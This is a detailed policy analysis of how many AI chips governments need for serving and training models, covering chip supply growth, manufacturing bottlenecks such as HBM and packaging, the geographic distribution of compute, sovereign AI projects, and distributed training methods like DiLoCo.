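- **Speed in chat.** Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack can write 400,000 tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, or about 5,600 per chip, when prompts have 8,000 tokens and answers 1,000. K3 has 3.25 times as many active parameters, which suggests about 1,700 per chip. This is a scaled estimate from a fitted calculation, not a measurement of K3.
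- **Speed with agents.** Agents send longer prompts. With 25,000 tokens in each, Epoch AI's estimate of output falls by 70%, which gives about 510 per chip.
- **Software.** An ordinary installation might reach only a third of these speeds. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports three times the peak output of vLLM, a widely used free serving program, on the same chips with a different DeepSeek model. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, but gaps of this size are plausible.
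- **Tokens in chat.** Ten answers a day of 1,000 tokens each make 10,000.
- **Tokens with light use of agents.** An agent's task takes 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, according to Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, an Nvidia article that cites data from the model marketplace OpenRouter. Ten such tasks come to 1.35 million tokens a day, nearly all of them input. At 25 input tokens for each output token, about 50,000 are output.
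- **Tokens with heavy use of agents.** Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI converts this to roughly a million output tokens per employee per day.

The lower number of chips in each row of the table assumes well-tuned software, and the higher one assumes a third of that speed.

| Users | Use | Output tokens per person per day | GB200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry with 20,000 staff | Chat | 10,000 | 4–12 |
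| Ministry with 20,000 staff | Light use of agents | 50,000 | 70–200 |
| Ministry with 20,000 staff | Heavy use of agents | 1 million | 1,400–4,100 |
| Country with 20 million daily users | Chat | 10,000 | 4,100–12,000 |
| Country with 20 million daily users | Light use of agents | 50,000 | 68,000–200,000 |
| Country with 20 million daily users | Heavy use of agents | 1 million | 1.4–4.1 million |

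A ministry that uses K3 only for chat needs fewer chips to serve its users than to run the model properly. A single group of 64 chips could serve between 100,000 and 310,000 chat users, so it makes sense for ministries to share one. Buying the same service from Moonshot would cost the ministry about $2 million a year at the list prices SemiAnalysis reports, assuming 250 working days. At that price, owning the hardware is a reasonable expense even if a government places no value on independence.

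The table could describe a country of 50 million people, 40% of whom use the model every day. If a GB200 equals about 2.5 H100s, a chat service for all of them would need between 10,000 and 31,000 H100-equivalents. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need 32,500 H100s for 90 days. A state that has enough chips for such a run could therefore use them to give its whole population a chatbot of nearly frontier quality, though the same chips could not do both at once.

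Light use of agents by everyone would take five to sixteen times as many chips as that training run. Heavy use by everyone is not possible for now, since Nvidia had sold only 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips worldwide by the end of 2025. But a million professionals using agents at Meta's intensity would need 68,000 to 200,000 chips, the same as light use by all 20 million people. A smaller model, the size of Kimi K2.6, would reduce the counts in the table by about two thirds.

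The agent rows are the least reliable because they depend so heavily on prompt length. SemiAnalysis built its benchmark from 393 recorded sessions in which its own staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the DeepSeek V4 runs, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. Epoch AI estimates that output with 128,000-token prompts is one-twelfth of output with 25,000-token prompts, which would multiply the figures in the agent rows by twelve.

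This is too pessimistic, because Epoch AI treats every request as new, whereas an agent resends mostly the same text at each step. Quilici and colleagues estimate that the chips can take more than 95% of the input from the cache if there is room to keep it. In their tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a B300 system had room for about 43 million tokens and a B200 system for 22 million. The B300 has only 50% more memory, but the model's weights take up the same space on both, so nearly all the extra memory is available for users' cached tokens. With 384 agents running, the B300s took 91% of the input from their fast memory, compared with 73% for the B200s with 196 agents.

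### A forecast for the Gulf

Strategy&, PwC's strategy consultancy, forecast in 2026 that the Gulf states would need 400,000 to 500,000 GPUs by 2028. Its analysts estimated how many tokens the region would process in training, fine-tuning and inference, then converted that estimate into FLOP per second and finally into a number of GPUs. They do not disclose the number of users, tokens per user, model sizes, GPU type or utilisation, so outsiders can only test the forecast by working backwards from the number of GPUs.

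The six Gulf states have about 60 million people. If 40% of them used K3 every day, the region would need 5,000 to 15,000 GB200s for chat and 80,000 to 245,000 for light use of agents, under the assumptions above. Training adds comparatively little unless the region plans many large runs at once. To fill 450,000 GB200s with inference, 2.2 to 6.6 million people (4 to 11% of the population, including children) would have to use agents as heavily as Meta's staff did in 2026.

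That could happen by 2028, but it would require very fast adoption. Strategy& doesn't state which chip it assumed, which matters almost as much, because 450,000 H100s have well under half the capacity of the same number of GB200s. Its conversion from tokens to FLOP per second also overlooks the memory limit, unless it assumed low utilisation. Strategy& expects the region to have spare computing power to export, and warns that a change in adoption could leave it with too much. The forecast is best read as an estimate of what the region would need if agents were widely adopted. A Gulf government that only wanted a secure assistant for its civil service could manage with a tiny fraction of that computing power.

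### Will there be enough capacity to go round?

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on FLOP per second (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Epoch AI built it because newer chips can improve on older ones by much more than the difference in raw speed (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

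In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with sales data and found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing speed had grown 2.6-fold. Newer chips evidently do far more agent work per FLOP. If a country had kept its share of the world's H100-equivalents that year by buying only older chips, its share of the capacity to run agents would have fallen by more than 40%. This matters most for countries that export controls restrict to older or weaker chips.

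The next generation could widen the gap. Koparkar claims that Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks can do up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300. This is Nvidia's own best-case figure, but even a third of that gain would make the table above very out of date. For a more direct measure, a government comparing offers could ask for results from a benchmark now run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which counts how many coding agents a system can serve at once, per megawatt, at an acceptable speed.

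Demand may be growing even faster. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers processed was growing about tenfold. It concluded that a "compute crunch" was probably near, especially for long prompts. Signs of one had already appeared that spring. Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their limits faster at peak hours, and OpenAI began closing its video service Sora while use of its coding assistant surged, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

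By Epoch AI's own numbers, there is more spare capacity than this suggests. It estimates worldwide traffic at about 5 billion tokens per second, including input. Running Kimi K2.6, the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion output tokens per second while processing eight times as many input tokens. The total, 180 billion tokens per second, is 36 times the traffic. At the estimated growth rates, demand would take more than three years to catch up with capacity, or about two years if everyone used a model as large as K3. With Li's faster growth rate for capacity, it would take between four and five years with Kimi K2.6. However, AI developers keep many of these chips for research, and longer prompts would use up the spare capacity sooner.

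In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans expects the shortage to pass because investment in data centres is enormous and efficiency is improving rapidly. He attributes the shortage of early 2026 to a sudden surge in a single use, software development. He may be right about that surge, but other office workers could take up agents in the same way. If demand grew tenfold, a single year of 4.6-fold growth would not keep up.

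In a shortage, a government that rents computing power would face higher prices, or quotas set by a foreign provider with more profitable customers. Owning chips protects against both, but chips bought now could be poor value compared with those on sale in two years. A few hundred chips are enough for chat across the whole civil service and modest use of agents in one or two ministries, so a government could buy those early and see how widely agents are used before committing to tens of thousands.

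## How fast the supply of AI chips is growing: sales and trade data

A government that postpones its main purchase of chips is counting on supply to keep growing and on getting a share of it. Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so the best public figures are estimates, mostly from Epoch AI. Supply is growing quickly, though more slowly than in 2023, and most of it goes to a few American companies.

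### How Epoch AI counts chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI divides this revenue among Nvidia's chip models, using what executives tell investors about the product mix, and then divides each model's revenue by an average price to estimate the number of chips. For the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, Epoch AI estimates about $126 billion of revenue up to October 2025. The chip count depends heavily on the price used, with 5 million chips at $25,000 each but only 4.2 million at $30,000.

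Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The model's total number of chips is close to Huang's, but its total in H100-equivalents is about 7% too low because it undercounts Blackwell chips, each of which has about 2.5 times the computing speed of an H100.

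The evidence on other companies is more limited. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and the manufacturing orders. Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs by dividing its estimate of what Google pays Broadcom by a price per chip based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips rely mainly on a disclosure by Amazon, and those for Huawei on outside analysts.

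Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The researchers are most confident in their Nvidia figures and least confident in their Amazon figures. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after switching to volumes that Amazon had disclosed. In January 2026, it had raised its estimate of the total computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%, because it had concluded that Google was moving to newer models faster than previously assumed.

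The series also counts chips at delivery, and buyers can take weeks or months to install them. It doesn't subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference while most of the stock is less than two years old. The growth rates are probably more reliable than the totals, because a price that is wrong by the same percentage every quarter doesn't affect the growth rates.

### Growth of 2.5-fold or 3.3-fold a year?

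In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could also reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has started shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

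Nine months earlier, in January, Epoch AI had put growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The headline described this as growth in total available capacity, but the researchers fitted both the January and October trends to quarterly sales, so the main difference between the estimates is the period they cover. In the January data, sales rose from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023, a 5.9-fold increase. The January trend includes that jump, but the October trend starts after it, in 2024.

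Gaps in the early data probably inflate the January figure too. The series includes sales by AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. In Epoch AI's table, these companies account for about a quarter of the computing power sold in early 2024, though Epoch AI considers the effect minimal because they made less than 10% of chips at that time. If their share had been similar in earlier years, growth since 2022 would be closer to threefold a year.

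The total stock of AI chips grows at the same rate as sales only if sales have grown steadily for several years. When sales growth slows, the stock keeps growing faster than sales for a while, because recent deliveries are still very large compared with all earlier ones. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and, in *AI chips*, that it grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If sales continue to grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will settle at that rate. An older Epoch AI series, which covers only Nvidia, gives a lower figure of 2.3-fold a year because it includes the years of slower growth before ChatGPT.

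| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute sold per quarter | 2023 | about 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Compute sold per quarter | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Compute sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Total stock | 2025 | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| Total stock | Year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold | 8.7 months |
| Total stock, Nvidia only | Since 2019 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |

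A government planning a purchase should use the growth in sales since 2024, because 2023 was exceptional. Over three years, 2.5-fold annual growth multiplies supply by 16, whereas 3.3-fold growth multiplies it by 36. A government that cares about its share of the world's compute should look at the total stock of chips rather than annual sales. A country that bought nothing in the year to mid-2026 lost more than 60% of its share.

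### More chips and better chips

The supply of AI computing power grows because factories make more chips and because each new generation is faster. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. The average chip therefore became about a fifth more powerful (2 / 1.65 ≈ 1.21), and most of the growth in computing power came from the larger number of chips.

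Growth cannot continue at that pace, since doubling every quarter would mean a 16-fold increase in a year. But newer models should keep raising the average. Broadcom began shipping the next TPU, the 8i, in its third quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, and Broadcom's chief executive claims that the 8i at least matches Nvidia's Rubin.

Over a longer period, more chips and better chips have contributed about equally to growth in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 systems, found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips in them grew 1.6-fold a year, which implies that performance per chip also grew about 1.6-fold.

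Better chips also give a buyer more computing power for the same money and electricity. The table below uses the prices, speeds and power ratings in Epoch AI's sales data. It covers only the chips, not servers or cooling.

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per chip | Price per H100-equivalent | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 700 W |
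| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | $37,000 | $14,600 | 475 W |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | $43,000 | $17,000 | 554 W |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | $11,700 | $5,000 | 412 W |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | $12,000 | $80,000 | 2,700 W |

The TPU price is what Google pays Broadcom, so an outside customer should expect to pay more. Nvidia designed the H20, a much slower version of its Hopper chips, to sell in China under US export controls. Per unit of peak speed, it costs more than three times as much as an H100, although its memory makes it better at inference than this comparison suggests. A country that can buy only restricted or older chips can still add more of them, but it misses the half of the growth that comes from better chips.

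For most purposes, a government needs little hardware compared with current production. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP requires 32,500 H100s, and in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent in TPUs every day and a half. But Google and Anthropic had a claim on most of those chips, so a government would have had to outbid them or wait.

### What limits production

An AI chip consists mainly of a processor and stacks of memory, joined in one package. Only a few companies can make the processors, make the memory or package them to the required standard. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers need the processors about 16 weeks before shipping the finished product and begin packaging about eight weeks before shipping. Even a buyer at the front of the queue would wait around four months for a chip that the factory had not yet started.

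**Advanced logic wafers** are the silicon discs on which factories print the processors. Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced kinds. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12% of this output for AI chips in 2025, and makers of phones, PCs and networking chips took most of the rest. If AI chip designers needed more wafers, they could outbid those customers without waiting for TSMC to build another factory.

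That will become harder because Rubin uses TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process and AI chips will take up a larger share of advanced wafers. If the number of AI chips grew 1.6-fold a year and each needed as much silicon as before, by 2028 they would need the equivalent of about half of 2025 output, up from 12%. TSMC would have to expand, or other customers would have to accept fewer wafers.

**Packaging** places the processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), TSMC's version, CoWoS, was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers bought nearly all the capacity. TSMC expanded its capacity from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 by the end of 2025. The shortage eased, though the four designers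 still take 80–85% of the total.

**High-bandwidth memory (HBM)** then became the tightest limit, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in large quantities, and all three have effectively sold out. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Newer chips worsen the shortage because they need more memory. A B300 has twice as much as an H200, so the HBM for a million H200s would equip only half a million B300s.

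The four designers' spending on chip components also rose, from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Epoch AI found that memory made up 63% of component costs by the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024.

Shortages can also affect who is allowed to buy. Under recent US policy, exporters must show that selling H200s to China won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. The condition applies only to China for now, but other countries could face a similar one if the memory shortage gets worse.

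Once chips arrive, they need sites and power. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counted more than 350 projects announced since early 2021 for data centre campuses of over 100 megawatts. North America accounted for 80% of the power in the 2025 proposals, and plans for the largest campuses include their own off-grid power supply. Many of these projects are still only announcements, so the total is a better guide to ambitions than to future supply.

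xAI, now part of SpaceX, installed gas turbines to power its Colossus 2 site in Memphis, Tennessee. It put them just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts the site's own generating capacity at about 1,300 megawatts.

Few governments would face this problem at first. The H100 cluster for a run of 10^26 FLOP draws about 38 megawatts, well below the threshold for Uptime Intelligence's list. A state also controls permits and often the grid, but not the supply of HBM, so electricity is the only limit in this chain that it can ease on its own. A country with plenty of spare power can therefore offer it to chip owners, but that could mean hosting chips that belong to others.

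### Where the chips go

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so is spread across all other countries. That share of the 15 million H100-equivalents sold by January 2026 would be about 2.7 million, enough in theory for about 80 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

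*Trends in AI Supercomputers* had earlier put the US share at about 75% and China's at 15%. The fall in China's share may not be real. The 2025 study added up the computing clusters its researchers could identify, whereas the newer estimate is based on shipments, and smuggled chips are hard to spot in trade records. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses the same kind of cluster data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. China's share could plausibly be several percentage points above 10%, but it would still be far below that of the United States.

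Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI bases this estimate partly on Nvidia's disclosures of how much of its revenue comes from large cloud companies. The similarity to the 72% of compute located in the United States is a coincidence, since the five companies have data centres in many other countries and other firms own some of the chips in the United States.

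The owner of a chip is often not its user. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company. It leaves out chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI estimates separately. That separate estimate excludes computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. US rules generally allow such rentals.

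The Stargate project in the United Arab Emirates shows how much these distinctions matter for sovereignty. G42, an Emirati company, owns the project, and OpenAI uses it. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the site would have 250,000 H100-equivalents by December and 2 million by the start of 2028. The chips would be in the UAE and owned by an Emirati company, but an American company would decide how most of them were used. At Sines in Portugal, the cloud company Nscale owns the chips and Microsoft uses them, so Portugal only hosts them.

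OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier while renting computing power, but their suppliers are under the same government as they are. Elsewhere, AI developers and their suppliers are often under different governments. Foreign companies probably control a large share of the 2.7 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China.

### The largest sites

Computing capacity at the biggest data centres has grown faster than the overall supply of AI chips. Epoch AI calculates from satellite images, permits and company statements that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year.

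| Date | Record site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

The last row, from Epoch AI's current data, is a useful test of the trend because the researchers published the trend earlier, in June. Extending it to the end of November gives about 1.4 million, almost exactly the size Colossus 2 reached.

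Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. It has as much capacity as 45 clusters, each big enough for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. As recently as 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked it second at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle at 1,037. These figures are approximate, since about one in five of the power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. New Carlisle has much less computing power per megawatt because it uses Amazon's Trainium chips.

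The 2025 study found that the power and hardware cost of the leading supercomputers doubled every year. It projected that the largest one in 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. Judging by its capacity, Colossus 2 has about 580,000 Blackwell chips. At the study's growth rates, a site of that size would reach both 2 million chips and 9 gigawatts in the second half of 2029, slightly earlier than the study projected.

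Known construction plans do not quite keep up with the seven-month trend, however. The trend would require a site of about 5 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, and the largest that Epoch AI projected in June was Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million. Plans also change, and in October Epoch AI cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.3 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Owners may announce more sites, but there is little time left to build one with 5 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028.

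Governments have played little part in this growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that private companies owned about 40% of the computing power in its dataset in 2019 and 80% in 2025. Epoch AI notes that Germany, Japan and France, long among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, now have only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters.

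## What states own now, and whether scattered chips can train one model

Many governments already have some AI chips and have announced plans for far more. Most of the chips now in operation are in clusters too small for a frontier training run, and these clusters have many different owners. A group of states could try to get around this by training one model across several clusters.

### What the CNAS index counts

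The Washington think tank CNAS tracks 185 sovereign AI projects in its index, last updated in August 2026. To qualify, a project needs government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests, and substantial public investment in domestic computing power, models or data. Infrastructure such as data centres and GPU clusters accounts for 59% of the projects, models for 32% and data for 9%. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than in the whole of 2024.

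The number of projects is a poor measure of capacity. A French supercomputer section with 112 AMD chips counts as one project, and so does a cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips.

Investment is much more concentrated in a few countries than projects are. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, and the top ten countries for about 90%. Elsewhere, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. CNAS acknowledges that these sums mix signalled intentions, signed contracts and money already spent, so they are not a measure of spending on chips.

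About 63% of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all projects, involve a US company. The true share is probably higher, since a project can use American chips without naming the vendor as a partner. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that disclose which open-weight model they adapted, 14 used Llama, from the US company Meta. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China being wholly independent of US technology in the near term.

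A state that owns American chips is still less exposed than one that rents them. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to US technology, according to The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026). Such a law could cut off foreign customers who rent chips over the internet.

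### Announced, funded and operating capacity

The European Union has two main programmes. Its 19 "AI factories" give researchers and smaller companies access to computing power, with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents at each site. Its "gigafactories" would be at least four times as large and would train frontier models. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025) describes a plan for five gigafactories, with a €20 billion fund to cover about a third of their capital cost. By November 2026 the plan was for seven sites for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's report on that month's meeting of EU leaders. The figures are hard to reconcile, because the original fund implied a capital cost of about €60 billion for only five sites.

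If all 19 AI factories reached their maximum size, they would have 475,000 H100-equivalents in total. Many will be much smaller. Spain's planned health-focused AI factory, for example, has a budget of $97 million, according to CNAS. At the prices given in earlier sections, that would buy only about 5,000 H100-equivalents, even if all of it were spent on Nvidia B200s and the equipment around them.

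The largest operating European cluster linked to these programmes is a commercial one, Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud in Munich. It opened in February 2026 and has 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to The Next Web (2026).

South Korea, by contrast, pays for models more than for buildings. Its science ministry gives grants to a consortium led by SK Telecom, but SK Telecom itself bought the 1,536 H200s that trained A.X K1. The government has not disclosed the amount of the grants, so the project adds nothing to South Korea's total in the index, even though it has produced a model.

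Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud has a disclosed budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Blackwell chips. At the same prices, 4,000 B200s with their equipment would cost about $190 million, or about 5% of the budget. The rest presumably pays for software, services and years of operation. The US company Oracle runs the cloud, so the emirate depends on American firms to supply the chips and run them.

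The table below shows how long each installation would need for a training run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, if it did nothing else.

| Installation | Status | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One EU gigafactory | Announced | 100,000 | 29 days |
| One EU AI factory at maximum size | Programme funded, sites at different stages | 25,000 | 117 days |
| Industrial AI Cloud, Munich | Operating | 25,000 | 117 days |
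| Abu Dhabi sovereign cloud | Operating | 10,000 | 290 days |
| SK Telecom's cluster | Operating | 1,536 | 5.2 years |

### Europe's 123,000 H100-equivalents

*Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, gives the most useful estimate for Europe as a whole. It estimates that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents operating at the start of 2026, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States. Its figures for 2030 include all confirmed and likely projects. The table gives two yearly growth rates because "2030" could mean the beginning or the end of the year.

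| | Start of 2026 | 2030 | Total growth | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 123,000 | 3.2 million | 26-fold | 1.9- to 2.3-fold |
| United States | 1.4 million | at least 19.4 million | 14-fold | 1.7- to 1.9-fold |

On these numbers, the US would go from having 11 times Europe's capacity to six times, but the absolute gap would grow from 1.3 million H100-equivalents to more than 16 million. Europe's relative improvement may not be real, because owners have not yet announced many of the data centres they will open in 2029 and 2030, and the US figure is only a minimum. Chip sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, much faster than either growth rate here, which also suggests that the lists are incomplete.

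Totals based on chip sales are far higher than RAND's. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the world's stock at the end of 2025 at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. If 72% of that was in the United States, as customs records suggest, the country had about 11 million, eight times RAND's figure. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a scenario for European AI policy, gives Europe 5% of the world's AI compute. That would be nearly 800,000 H100-equivalents, more than six times RAND's figure for Europe.

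Several things probably explain the difference. Inventories include only the sites researchers can find, and owners disclose little. Sieker's list of large clusters has question marks for the capacity of many sites, including Google's Papillion campus in Nebraska. Inventories also tend to leave out small sites. Sieker's list starts at 30,000 GPUs, so it would miss an ordinary cloud data centre with a few hundred chips that answer users' requests. Sales figures also include chips that owners haven't installed yet.

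Counts of planned capacity can also be too high. AI World warns that a proposed Dutch gigafactory might become one of the EU's gigafactories. If so, AI World's forecast would count the same site twice.

The comparison between regions is more reliable than either total. RAND's inventory implies that the United States has 11 times as much capacity as Europe, and the shares based on other data imply about 14 times. The lower totals may be more relevant to training, because a few hundred chips in a cloud data centre are little help with a large run.

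### Twenty-four days on paper

At 40% utilisation, 123,000 H100s perform about 4.9 × 10^19 useful FLOP per second and would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 24 days. At the 21% utilisation that SK Telecom achieved with A.X K1, they would need 45 days. Europe therefore has enough chips for a run as large as those behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models, if it could use them all at once.

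A state can't use all its public chips to train one model, partly because the chips have other users. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, a 2026 account of Switzerland's Apertus model, explains that academic computing centres have to support many kinds of scientific work on general-purpose machines. Commercial AI developers build clusters for a single purpose. Even favoured projects get a small share of public machines. On 19 June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium called Europa to build a European frontier model, according to *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026) by Domyn, the AI company that leads the consortium. Europa will get up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme, for one year, Enterprise DNA reports.

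Even if EuroHPC owned all 123,000 H100-equivalents in RAND's count, 2.5% of them would be only about 3,100. Those could perform just under 4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. The real figure must be much lower. Another public project, OpenEuroLLM (2026), reported in March that it still had significant difficulty securing enough compute for its final models.

Separate ownership makes pooling harder still. EGI, a federation of computing centres for European research, already links GPUs at seven sites. According to *AI in the EGI e-infrastructure* (2026), it lacks both well-defined uses that require chips in several countries and a sustainable business model for cross-border use. A government that paid for a supercomputer will want to know what it gets in return for lending it to a neighbouring country.

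The machines also differ. Finland's LUMI uses AMD chips, for example, while the Dutch supercomputer Snellius has Nvidia H100s. Each has its own software, queue and limit on how long a job may run. The network between them is far slower than the links inside a data centre, and too slow for ordinary training methods.

### How distributed training works

In ordinary training, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different pieces of text. After every step, they exchange their proposed changes to the parameters, average them and apply the result, so the copies stay identical. No group can start the next step until the slowest has finished.

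For a model with 500 billion parameters, about the size of A.X K1, one set of changes takes up a terabyte at two bytes per parameter. A link of 100 gigabits per second needs 80 seconds to send it:

(8 × 10^12 bits) ÷ (10^11 bits per second) = 80 seconds

Suppose a training step takes 10 seconds and an exchange of changes between sites takes 80 seconds. If the sites exchanged changes after every step and waited for them to arrive, the chips would be idle 89% of the time. If they did so every hundred steps, the chips would work for 1,000 seconds before each 80-second wait, and would be idle 7% of the time.

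DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes these rarer exchanges possible:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for a set number of steps, often between 30 and 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference summarises everything its copy has learned in that round.
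4. The sites send these differences to one another or to a central server, usually in a compressed form.
5. The server averages the differences and updates the shared model. It also carries over some of the direction of earlier updates, which works better than plain averaging.
6. Every site receives the updated model and starts the next round.

The copies drift apart during step 2, and the average of several diverging models is usually a little worse than one model trained on all the data. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text, in a small experiment with two sites. Perplexity rose from 34.1 with an exchange at every training step to 35.4 with one every 128 steps and 36.4 with one every 512. Total traffic fell from 200,000 gigabytes to 94 and then 24. With four sites, the 128-step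 version did slightly better than ordinary training, so differences this small may be partly chance.

Splitting training across more sites also makes it less efficient. Epoch AI cites a result that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Europe's 24 days would then become 36. Extending the same trend to 19 AI factories gives a factor of about 1.8, or 43 days, which is slower but not prohibitively so.

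Compression reduces the traffic further. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over 1,000 kilometres of fibre and found that sending 5 bits per parameter instead of 16 tripled the number of updates the link could carry. In the simulation, a single wavelength of light carried 158 billion values per second, enough to send an update for a 500-billion-parameter model in about three seconds. Training could also tolerate missing 2% of rounds. However, the 5-bit result comes from a model with only 22,000 parameters, and in a larger test a few errors in the numbers that set the update's scale ruined the run. The simulation is better evidence that fibre has the capacity than that a large model would tolerate such crude updates.

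Google's newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, removes most of the waiting. Each site continues to train while it sends one small fragment of the model at a time. A central program combines whatever has arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. If a site fails, the others carry on. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With the chips split into eight groups, the system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could continue on fewer chips after a failure.

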